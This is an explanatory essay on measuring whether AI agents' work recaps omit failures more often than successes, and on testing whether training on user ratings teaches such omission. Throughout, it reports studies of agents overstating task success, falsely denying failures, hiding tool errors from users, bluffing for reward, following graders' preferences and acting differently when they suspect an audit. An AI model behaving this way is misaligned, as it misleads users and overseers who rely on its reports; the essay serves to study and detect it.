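An agent discloses a failure only if it tells the user that something went wrong. If it undercharged a bakery, "I invoiced the bakery on the 12th" mentions the job but doesn't disclose the undercharge. Denying a failure doesn't disclose it either. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) found that agents' final reports mentioned a security problem in only 13 of the 62 trials where the agents had triggered it, and that some of those reports falsely denied that the harmful code had run.

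The auditor also needs a rule for counting statements that cover several outcomes at once. "Six invoices needed correcting" could reasonably count as disclosing six failures, and "I sent 30 correct invoices" as disclosing 30 successes. "There were a few billing hiccups" is too vague to count. Whatever rule the auditor chooses has to be the same for successes and failures.

Some statements in a recap will match nothing on the event list. If the log contradicts a statement, the auditor counts it separately as a false claim. If the statement is true, the event list was incomplete, and the auditor should note this but leave the event out of the calculation. An event added because the recap mentioned it would always count as disclosed, so if recaps mostly mention successes, this would make the gap look larger than it is.

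The measures are then:

- Disclosure rate for successes, *D*_S: successes that the recaps mention, divided by all successes on the event list.
- Disclosure rate for failures, *D*_F: failures that the recaps mention, divided by all failures on the event list.
- Disclosure gap: *D*_S − *D*_F.

Suppose an audit covers 100 recaps whose event lists contain 2,000 successes and 500 failures in total. The recaps mention 800 of the successes and 75 of the failures. The disclosure rates are 40% for successes and 15% for failures, so the gap is 25 percentage points. The gap can't be calculated for a single recap if its month had no failures, because there is no disclosure rate for failures. Pooling the events across recaps avoids this problem.

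The auditor should always report the two rates along with the gap. If recaps mention 4% of successes and 1% of failures, the gap is only 3 points, even though a success is four times as likely as a failure to appear. Very different recaps can also have the same gap. In the invoicing month, a recap that lists 12 of the 30 successes and none of the 10 failures has a gap of 40 points. A recap that lists all 30 successes and the 6 failures the owner already knew about has the same gap, since its rates are 100% and 60%. If the event list had missed the 4 undercharged invoices, the second recap would have had a gap of zero.

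### Why total omission doesn't show selectivity

The share of the log that a recap leaves out doesn't show whether the recap is selective, though it would be easier to measure because it doesn't require an event list. Every short recap leaves out most of what happened. In a month with 30 successes and 10 failures, a recap that mentions 3 successes and 1 failure omits 90% of the events, but it includes 10% of each kind. A recap that mentions 27 successes and 6 failures omits less than 18% of the events, yet it includes 90% of the successes and only 60% of the failures, a gap of 30 points.

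Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured total omission in real work. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. The researchers treated the agent's last message in each session as its report. These were ordinary end-of-task reports, not recaps written ahead of a delayed rating.

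A language model split each report into claims. Fixed rules then matched claims that named a file or a command to the log, and a language model acting as adjudicator handled most of the rest. Omission was the share of tool calls that no claim matched:

omission = 1 − (tool calls matched by at least one claim) / (all tool calls)

Mean omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, so the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. In a related test, a language model tried to reconstruct from the report alone how many actions of each of six types the agent had taken. It recovered roughly a fifth of them.

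Much of this omission is due to length and how the study counted. The median session had 59 tool calls and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one call, so a session with these numbers could not score below 0.93, even if each claim referred to a different action. The claim "I updated twelve files" would get credit for only one edit. Many tool calls also don't matter to the user, who rarely needs to know that the agent opened a file.

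Comparing sessions that went well with sessions that didn't comes closest to measuring selectivity. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written (95% interval 0.6 to 2.5). This estimate adjusts for session length and the number of actions and claims. Adjusting for claims may hide part of the effect, because an agent could conceal a bad session by writing a shorter report with fewer claims.

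A difference of 1.6 points only weakly supports the idea that agents hide their failures, but it doesn't refute that idea. If failures make up a share *p* of an agent's actions, its report mentions a fraction *D*_S − *p* × gap of all actions. Two groups of sessions with the same disclosure rates therefore differ in omission by the gap times the difference in *p*. Since these reports mentioned only about a tenth of all actions, the gap could hardly exceed 10 points. Suppose agents were as selective as possible, mentioning 10% of successful actions and no failed ones. Omission would then differ by 1.6 points if 26% of actions failed in the corrected sessions and 10% in the others.

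The 1.6 points could also arise without selectivity, for example if corrected sessions involved more trial and error that nobody would want described. Later corrections are only a rough sign of failure, because developers also change code for reasons of taste and don't notice every fault. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor has to classify individual events as successes or failures, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not set out to do.

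Their study also suggests that counting tool calls can't detect when a report omits a planned step that the agent never took. Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps in their stated plans. These steps leave no tool calls, so omitting them from the report doesn't raise the omission score. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55).

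Part of that correlation comes from the definitions. When the log contains every planned step in order, a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log. It would still be sensible for an auditor to compare the agent's plan with the log and add to the event list any promised steps that never happened.

### Comparing events of similar importance

Recaps should mention important events more often than trivial ones, so even an impartial recap will have a disclosure gap if most failures are trivial and most successes are not. The table divides the events from the earlier example into the three levels of importance. For successes, the level reflects how much depended on the job.

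| Importance | Successes mentioned | Failures mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 20 of 400 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 0 points |
| Moderate | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 0 points |
| Severe | 480 of 600 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 0 points |
| All events | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 75 of 500 (15%) | 25 points |

At every level of importance, the agent mentions failures at the same rate as successes. The overall gap of 25 points exists only because 80% of the failures are minor, compared with 20% of the successes.

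An auditor can remove this effect by calculating the gap at each level of importance and averaging the results, with each level weighted by its share of the failures. This adjusted gap, which is zero in the table, compares the failures with successes that have the same mix of importance.

However, the average can hide a serious problem. Suppose the agent had mentioned 60 of the minor failures, 15 of the moderate ones and none of the 50 severe ones. The recaps would still mention 75 failures. The adjusted gap would also still be zero, because the agent would mention minor failures more often than minor successes, exactly offsetting the effect of omitting every severe failure. The auditor should therefore report the gap at each severity level and pay most attention to the severe one.

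### Putting an interval around the gap

If every event had its own independent chance of being mentioned, the standard error of the gap would be

√[*D*_S(1 − *D*_S)/*n*_S + *D*_F(1 − *D*_F)/*n*_F]

where *n*_S and *n*_F are the numbers of successes and failures on the event list. With the numbers above, this is √(0.4 × 0.6/2,000 + 0.15 × 0.85/500), or about 1.9 points. The 95% interval around 25 points would run from about 21 to 29.

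The true standard error is probably larger, because events in the same recap are not independent. A recap with a paragraph about problems may well mention several failures, while a recap without one mentions none. In an extreme case, each of the 100 recaps has five failures to report, and 15 recaps mention all five while the other 85 mention none. The audit then has 100 independent observations of how the agent treats failures instead of 500, so the standard error of the gap rises to about 3.7 points and the interval widens to between 18 and 32.

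Clustering can also reduce the uncertainty in the difference between the two rates. If longer recaps mention more successes and more failures, some of the variation between recaps cancels out when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other.

A bootstrap allows for both effects. The auditor draws 100 recaps at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the gap from all the events in the recaps drawn. The auditor repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 such resamples to compare two methods of finding false claims, keeping all the claims from each report together.

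Recaps for the same user may also resemble one another. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a correlation of 0.082 between the omission scores of sessions from the same software project. With roughly 25 sessions per project, even this small correlation would make the standard error of a simple average about 70% larger. They allowed for this when they estimated the 1.6-point difference. An auditor with several recaps per user should resample users instead of recaps. An audit of only a handful of users can't produce a reliable confidence interval, no matter how many events it covers.

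### When the matcher makes mistakes

An audit of thousands of events will probably use a language model to decide which events a recap mentions. This matcher can overlook real mentions and credit events that the recap never mentioned. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show how such errors affect a comparison of two rates:

measured difference = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true difference

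In a recap audit, the matcher's true-positive rate is the share of mentioned events that it credits, and its false-positive rate is the share of unmentioned events that it wrongly credits. If both rates are the same for successes and failures, the measured gap between how often recaps mention successes and how often they mention failures is smaller than the true gap, but it has the correct sign as long as the matcher does better than chance. If the rates differ between successes and failures, the measured gap can disappear or reverse.

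The table shows what happens to the true rates of 40% and 15%, assuming that the matcher finds every real mention.

| Unmentioned events wrongly credited | Measured rate, successes | Measured rate, failures | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| 10% of both kinds | 46% | 23.5% | 22.5 points |
| 10% of successes, 36.5% of failures | 46% | 46% | 0 points |
| 10% of successes, 50% of failures | 46% | 57.5% | −11.5 points |

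A matcher could easily be more lenient about failures than about successes. It might accept "I resolved some billing issues" as a mention of every billing error that month, or count an undercharged invoice as disclosed because the recap names the customer. This mistake is less likely with successes, because naming a job that went well usually discloses the success.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that their own adjudicator was very lenient. They checked 99 claims by hand, without seeing its verdicts, and decided whether the log supported each one. The adjudicator accepted 67% of the claims, while the human reader accepted 36%. Agreement was poor (kappa = 0.185). The adjudicator accepted 37 claims that the reader rejected, and rejected 7 that the reader accepted. For example, the reader rejected the claim "All tests pass" because the agent had searched the test files but never run them.

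By these counts, the adjudicator accepted about 81% of the claims that the reader accepted and 59% of those that the reader rejected. A matcher with these error rates for both successes and failures would shrink a true gap of 25 points to about 5.5 points. This is only a rough illustration, because deciding whether a log supports a claim differs from deciding whether a recap mentions an event, and the 99 claims were not a simple random sample.

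Because of this result, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the adjudicator's finding that 35.3% of claims lacked support. They kept the omission result, arguing that a lenient adjudicator can only credit too many actions, so true omission would be higher than 0.906. That argument is reasonable for the average, but it doesn't apply to the 1.6-point difference between corrected and uncorrected sessions. Equal leniency in both groups would make the difference look too small, while unequal leniency could distort it in either direction.

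An auditor can correct for the matcher's known error rates with the formula that the previous section applied to Peng and colleagues' model readers. The formula uses separate error rates for successes and failures, so the auditor needs to check a sample of each by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) comes with code that calculates the corrected rate and its confidence interval.

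Suppose the auditor checks the matcher only on successes and finds that it wrongly counts 10% of unmentioned successes as mentioned. Suppose it also wrongly counts 36.5% of unmentioned failures, and the measured mention rate is 46% for both successes and failures. Correcting both rates with the 10% figure gives 40% for each, so there still appears to be no gap. Correcting the failure rate with the matcher's error rate on failures gives the true 15%.

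In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used language models to judge two other models' answers to exam questions, then corrected the results for the judges' errors. In biology, the judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction was sometimes less accurate than no correction.

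Separate checks add uncertainty to the corrected rates. If the auditor estimates the 10% error rate for failures by hand-checking 100 unmentioned failures, the estimate has a standard error of 3 points. This adds a standard error of about 2.8 points to the corrected disclosure rate for failures, more than the 1.9 points from sampling 2,500 independent events. Checking more failures by hand may therefore narrow the interval more than adding events to the audit. The bootstrap should resample the hand-checked events as well as the recaps.

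The auditor also has to choose between matchers, and simple accuracy is a poor guide. The recaps in the example mention only 75 of 500 failures, so a matcher that never credits a failure is right 85% of the time. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of mentioned events that the matcher credits and the share of unmentioned events that it leaves uncredited. The matcher that never credits anything scores 50% on this measure, the same as guessing. They also show that F1 scores and kappa can change with the proportion of positive cases, even when the judge's accuracy on positive and negative cases stays the same.

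### Why checking for false claims isn't enough

A recap audit should count false claims as well as omissions, and tools for finding false claims are further developed than tools for finding omissions. Yang and colleagues studied "unfaithful" claims, which the agent's records either contradict or do not establish. This category is broader than false claims, since an unsupported claim might be true.

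Researchers drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat and took one report from each where they could, which left 435 reports about work the agent had done. One author checked the claims in each report against the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the results. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The true share could be higher, because the records did not always show whether a claim was faithful.

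Yang and colleagues studied the kinds of unfaithful claims agents make by collecting cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 claims from these cases into four categories and eleven subtypes. A few claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reports "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
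| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reports 14 pending tasks when there are 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent states a guess about why audio is silent as fact |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent says a fix is part of a set of changes that had been merged over an hour before the fix existed |

The largest subtype, with 110 claims, is overstated completeness, in which the agent claims to have finished everything although a required part is missing. In the next two, the agent promises that the software will work under conditions it doesn't handle (71 claims) or treats an intermediate step as proof of the final result (56). These proportions describe problems that users noticed and agents admitted, so claims that are harder to check may be more common than they appear in the table.

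Yang and colleagues used the taxonomy to build FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares them with the records, labels each as faithful or unfaithful, and gives its evidence. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the annotated reports. The baseline was the same model, simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
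|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Faithful claims left unflagged | 97.76% | 95.83% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. Each F1 score combines the share of cases found with the share of labels that were right. On the balanced accuracy that Collot and colleagues prefer, FaithDetector scores about 92% and the baseline about 78%. The detector still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, but it would be a useful first pass over a large set of recaps.

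FaithDetector starts from the claims in a report, so it can't find selective omissions. Even a perfect version of it would pass a recap that accurately describes 12 successful invoices and omits the other 28 jobs, whether those jobs all succeeded or all failed.

An agent can turn an overstated success into an omission by deleting a few words. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing domains. The agent changed one form but left plain text boxes elsewhere on the page, and reported "All changes are in place". If it had written only that it had updated the form, the report would have been true, but the user still would not have known about the remaining text boxes. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims favours omission.

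Auditors should measure false claims and the disclosure gap on the same recaps. If false claims become rarer while the gap grows, the agent may be saying less about its failures. Smyth and colleagues counted both problems in OverclaimBench and found that 59% to 96% of incomplete reviews, depending on the model, came with a misleading report.

### How often users notice misreporting

Evidence from complaints takes less work to gather than evidence from audits, because users complain without being asked. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 projects for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model extracted these episodes, and a second pass removed those without enough evidence in the conversation. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 of the remaining 16,118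 episodes and judged 93% of the sample to be genuine.

Agents misreported the status of their work in 22.58% of the episodes. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misunderstanding what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. Typically, the agent said a feature worked or the tests had passed, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. The share was 20.36% when developers used an agent inside a code editor and 26.66% when they used one from the command line, where they tend to delegate larger tasks. The two groups also used different agents for different work, so delegation may not explain the difference.

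Misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, even as the overall rate of episodes per user message fell. However, the share's rise within each of the two groups was not statistically significant, and some of the overall increase may have come from the growing number of command-line sessions.

These percentages are shares of complaints, not of sessions. Roughly, 22.58% of 16,118 episodes is about 3,640, or 18 for every 100 sessions, and some sessions contain more than one. When Yang and colleagues checked the records themselves, they found unfaithful claims in 37% of reports. The comparison is loose because the two samples overlap only partly and their units differ, but it suggests that developers leave many unfaithful claims unchallenged.

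Complaints are even less useful for measuring omissions. Tang and colleagues could count only the problems that developers raised in the conversation, and developers can't raise a failure they never learn about. The owner of the invoicing firm might complain about a recap that left out one of the six known failures, but not about one that left out the four undercharged invoices. The complaint rate can therefore be low even when the disclosure gap is large.

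## Testing whether training taught the omission

An audit can find a disclosure gap without finding its cause. The model may have learned to leave out failures in pretraining, from the many human reports that dwell on successes. The owner may have asked for a short recap, or the agent may not have noticed its failures. Only the part of the gap that training on ratings caused counts as learned omission, and only that part will change if the developer collects ratings differently.

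As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained an agent on delayed ratings given after agent-written recaps and then measured whether it omitted more. The five tests here are therefore proposals, although researchers have used similar designs to study related behaviour.

| Possible cause | What the tests should find |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | The gap exists before training on ratings begins and barely changes |
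| A request for brevity | The gap shrinks when the prompt allows a longer recap |
| Failures the agent didn't notice | The agent can't answer questions about them |
| Ratings that depend on the recap | The gap grows in training, but less so if raters never see the recaps |

### Auditing successive checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves during training. The auditor gives every checkpoint the same logs, prompt and length limit, then calculates the disclosure gap for each. If each checkpoint described its own work instead, the gap could change simply because an agent fails less often, and at different jobs, as it improves.

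A gap that starts growing when training on ratings begins is weak evidence of learned omission, because the same training run may also include lessons in concise writing or examples of polished business reports. With fixed logs, each checkpoint describes another model's work, and it may report that model's mistakes more readily than its own. The auditor can check for this by repeating the audit on logs of each checkpoint's own work.

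Two checkpoints aren't enough to test whether training taught the omission, because honesty can fall and then recover. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether a program was correct. The models got a fixed reward for answering "correct", which nobody checked, and a different reward for answering "buggy" if they gave an input that made the program fail. They could therefore bluff by calling a buggy program correct, and would always be rewarded for it. When the reward for finding bugs was just high enough to favour honesty, the models first moved towards bluffing and almost stopped reporting bugs, then recovered. An audit at the low point would have suggested that the reward had permanently taught them to bluff.

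The auditor also needs to judge every checkpoint by a standard that training hasn't already taught the model to satisfy. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model trained on scores from an automated judge that used a list of criteria. During training, the model increasingly claimed to have met the criteria even when the requested explanation was missing, and the judge could still give it high scores. The researchers regraded responses from different stages of training with a stricter judge, which had to quote supporting text for each criterion. A lenient matcher in a recap audit could similarly miss that omissions were increasing.

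### Training matched copies

A developer can isolate the recap's effect on the rating by training two copies of a model on the same jobs. Both copies write recaps, but only one copy's raters read them before rating. ("Randomly withholding recaps to measure their effect on ratings" covers how to assign users at random.) The auditor then measures both copies' disclosure gaps on one set of logs.

| Copy | Gap before training | Gap after training | Change |
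|---|---|---|---|
| Raters read the recap | 10 points | 25 points | +15 |
| Raters don't read the recap | 10 points | 13 points | +3 |

Comparing the changes attributes 15 − 3 = 12 points to the recap-dependent rating. This assumes that the first copy's gap would also have grown by 3 points if its raters had not read the recaps. Because both copies start as the same model, subtracting 13 from 25 gives the same answer. The starting measurement is still useful because it shows that 10 of the final 25 points were there before training.

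Comparing models from different companies can't show whether training taught the omission. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues found that Grok-4.6 did not mention the unread files in 54 of its 82 incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 never did this in 61 incomplete reviews, but it falsely claimed a full review in 36 of them. The models differ in their pretraining, their rewards and the software around them, and any of these could explain the difference.

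The 3 points in the second copy may also come from the ratings. Months with more failures tend to get lower ratings, and those are also the months when an honest recap has failures to mention. The training algorithm makes everything the agent wrote in a low-rated month less likely, including honest admissions that the rater never read. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports this side effect in models rewarded only for solving puzzles. In all 517 relevant groups of answers, the reward counted against admitting failure. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, shielding the admissions from this signal raised the disclosure rate by an average of 19 percentage points.

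A third copy can test this explanation. Its raters don't read the recap, and the developer excludes the recap's words from the training update. If the third copy's gap stays at 10 points, the ratings probably caused all 15 points of growth in the first copy, with 12 coming from raters reading the recap and 3 from the algorithm penalising honest recaps of bad months.

Even the 12 points don't prove that raters rewarded the omission of failures itself. They may have preferred short recaps, and failures often take more words to explain than successes. Holding recap length constant in training would test this. Showing raters the recaps may also make ratings higher or less varied, which can change the size of training updates.

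Bottman and Oblomkov's control for the size of the reward could help with this last problem. In one version of their training, an honest answer earned a reward only if a program confirmed the supporting evidence. In the other, a "lottery", rewards were random but had the same average at the start. They compared the two on a logic task in which honest answers initially earned 5% less than bluffs. All four models trained with the real check ended up giving the honest verdict in 68% to 85% of the cases where bluffing was possible, while all four trained with the lottery collapsed into bluffing. For recaps, the developer could train another copy on the same ratings shuffled between episodes. This would keep the average and spread the same, but the ratings would no longer depend on the recap's content.

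### Why one training run isn't enough

Repeating the same training procedure can produce models that differ widely in how often they admit failure. Feng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, puzzles that required combining four numbers to reach a target. They first taught it to report failed attempts, then rewarded it only for correct solutions. They ran this second stage 20 times with different random seeds, which set the order of the puzzles and the model's random choices when it answers.

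The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but they admitted between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures. On average, the admission rate fell only from 67.7% to 62.8%. Ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below it, so a developer who trained the model once could have concluded that training improved honesty or that it damaged honesty, depending on the run.

Even with the seed fixed, the admission rate ranged from 18.6% to 84.8% across six versions that differed only in how the computer divided up the calculations, which affects rounding errors. The researchers also restarted training from a saved midpoint with different random choices from then on. In the most variable of eight such tests, ten continuations of the same half-trained model ended with admission rates between 11.2% and 88.0%.

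A range of 25.7% to 90.3% across 20 runs suggests a standard deviation of about 17 points. If disclosure gaps varied this much, two runs of the same procedure would differ by more than 12 points over half the time. A developer would then need over 30 runs of each copy for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, about four runs of each would be enough. Auditing more recaps from the same run doesn't help, because it measures that model more precisely but doesn't show how another run would have turned out.

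Omission may vary less between training runs if ratings directly and consistently favour it. Feng and colleagues taught models to use the phrase "Thanks for the question" with no rule for when to use it, and its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use the phrase, the models from 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

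The researchers also made disclosure more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers. A developer testing for learned omission should leave this penalty out, because it could suppress the change the test is meant to detect.

### Inserting a single failure

Real successes and failures differ in many ways, even when they have the same importance grade. Paired logs avoid this problem. In one log, the agent invoices a bakery correctly. The other is identical except that the agent uses last year's hourly rate and charges $200 too little. The model writes many recaps of each log, in separate sessions so that no session includes both logs.

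Suppose the model mentions the bakery in 60% of recaps when the invoice is correct, but in only 20% when the invoice is wrong. The failure must have caused the difference, since the customer, the size of the job and its place in the log are the same. But if the model's recaps were equally selective before it was trained on ratings, the habit came from somewhere else. The auditor therefore has to run the test on checkpoints from before and after training, preferably for both matched copies.

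Brevity could still explain the result, because an undercharge takes more words to describe than a routine invoice. To test this, the auditor can create a third log with a harmless complication, such as a customer who changes address halfway through the job. If the model omits the bakery just as often in this version, it is probably leaving out whatever takes long to explain, not failures specifically. The auditor also has to update every total that depends on the altered invoice, or the model may react to the inconsistency.

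Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, used this approach to study false claims in the shopping task from the RLHS experiments. They made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

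| What the chatbot knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The chatbot's claims changed most when the truth was unknown or unwelcome. This is strong evidence that the training changed how the chatbot reported bad news, but without a matched copy trained on a different reward, we can't tell which part of the training was responsible. The figures also measure false claims, not omissions. Liang and colleagues separately report that RLHF increased "paltering", misleading people with literally true statements. One example is praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks, which is much like a selective recap.

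### Changing whether the reader will rate the work

An auditor can also give the model the same log twice, changing only whether the owner will rate the work after reading the recap. Both recaps should be for the same person with the same needs. If the unrated one went to a bookkeeper who corrects invoices, the model would have good reason to mention more errors.

If the gap is larger when the prompt says the recap will be rated, and this difference appears only after training on ratings, the result supports learned omission. Finding no difference doesn't rule it out, because a model that has written every recap for a rater may have learned to omit failures for all readers. The model might also respond as if the prompt were false, or as if the mention of a rating meant it was being tested.

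To avoid relying on the prompt, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI used training to change what models believed about their graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they trained copies of a model on thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, an automated grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

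The researchers tested this with early and late training checkpoints of a version of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. They gave each checkpoint a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. The model could complete the task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
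|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The effect of beliefs about the grader grew by 62 points between the two checkpoints. In a similar test on log falsification, the effect was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. The late model could simply have been more suggestible, so the researchers also ran tests with harmless choices of coding style. Across 14 evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI leaders. When the documents described a conflict between users' and leaders' preferences, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little during training.

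For recaps, the documents could describe raters who reward omitting failures and developers who want full disclosure, or the reverse. If the late checkpoint's disclosure gap follows the raters' described preferences much more than the early checkpoint's does, training has probably made the model's recaps more sensitive to what raters want.

The method needs careful checking before use. Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. It usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations. They also had to revise the documents many times to get reliable results, so finding no effect with a new model could mean that the documents didn't work. Their evidence that sensitivity to graders grows comes from a single training run. The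 test could also miss learned omission entirely, because an agent can learn to omit failures without any belief about raters.

### Asking about the omitted failure

If the recap omits the undercharged bakery, the auditor can ask the model whether the bakery paid the right amount. A correct answer shows that the model can find the failure in the log. Agents can often answer such questions, according to the CTXGAP study covered in "Requiring the agent to disclose its failures". Training is more likely to have taught the omission if later checkpoints answer these questions as well as earlier ones but mention fewer failures unprompted.

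The question can also make the model check something it had overlooked. An open question, such as whether anything went wrong that month, reveals less than one that names the bakery. The auditor should also ask about correct invoices, because a model that says every invoice was wrong would otherwise seem to know about every failure. If the model denies a real failure, the auditor still can't tell whether it missed the failure or is concealing it.

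Researchers can also look for knowledge that a model doesn't express. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions and treated the probability the model gave each answer as its belief. They found that RLHF weakened the connection between the model's beliefs and its claims more than it damaged the beliefs. Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They fitted it before training, and it could still identify the correct verdict on one version of the logic task after the model had collapsed into bluffing. A probe can show that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it when writing.

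A model that leaves a failure it has detected out of its recap may not have learned to hide it. In Feng and colleagues' puzzle experiments, models nearly always reached a point where they could have begun reporting a failure, but they varied widely in whether they did. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before such a report made reports more common and more consistent, while adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make them more consistent. An auditor should therefore try several recap formats, including one with a heading for problems, before attributing an omission to the ratings.

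### The nearest training evidence

The most direct evidence that user feedback can teach an agent to hide failures comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for a ticket and the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback if the chatbot mentioned the error.

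The chatbot learned to stop mentioning that the booking tool had failed. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or kept asking for details as if the tool had worked. These last two responses can hide the failure without any false claim. Before training, the chatbot had almost always behaved acceptably in this setting, and the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. However, the simulated users rated the conversation immediately, so the experiment didn't test whether delayed ratings would have the same effect.

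A related experiment suggests that recap audits should include different kinds of users. In a therapy setting, only some users rewarded the chatbot for supporting harmful desires. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what it knew about them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. An agent might similarly omit failures from its recaps only for owners who seem unlikely to check, and an audit with one typical owner wouldn't detect this.

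In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked 45 people to judge the results within 3 to 10 minutes. Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the models' work was barely more accurate. In the question-answering test with a reward model built for that task, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0%. For programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Some of the question-answering model's misleading arguments relied on selected quotations from the passage.

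These results are much weaker evidence than they first appeared. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the short extracts given to the question-answering model. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. Neither model could determine which answers were right, so training could reward only persuasive arguments.

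When researchers gave both models the full passages and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the sign of reward hacking disappeared. They retested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that the original effect was entirely an artefact. They also accept that training on user feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Anyone testing recaps should first confirm that the agent has enough information to do its job and recognise its failures. Otherwise, it can get a higher rating by writing more persuasively but not by doing better work.

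Agents trained since then also show rewards rising faster than real performance. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained an agent to operate computer applications and scored every attempt with both a reward model and a fixed set of rules. With one reward model, CUAJudge, approvals rose by 30.1 points over 75 training steps, but passes under the rules rose by only 5.1, a gap of 25 points. With the researchers' own reward model, the gap was 4.2 points. The gap depends on the reward model, but these figures don't show whether the agent won approval through what it wrote or through what it did on the screen.

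A modified version of the RLHS experiments could provide the missing test. Researchers could train two copies of the chatbot, letting one describe the outcome to simulated users itself and using Liang and colleagues' world model to describe it for the other. They could then measure how each copy's disclosure gap changed. This would be much faster than waiting months for real users' ratings, although simulated users may be easier or harder to mislead than people.

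### When the model recognises an audit

All five tests can fail if the model behaves differently when it suspects an audit. Højmark and colleagues give examples of this from their own evaluations. One model wrote that it would choose what users wanted because graders would reward that choice. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style.

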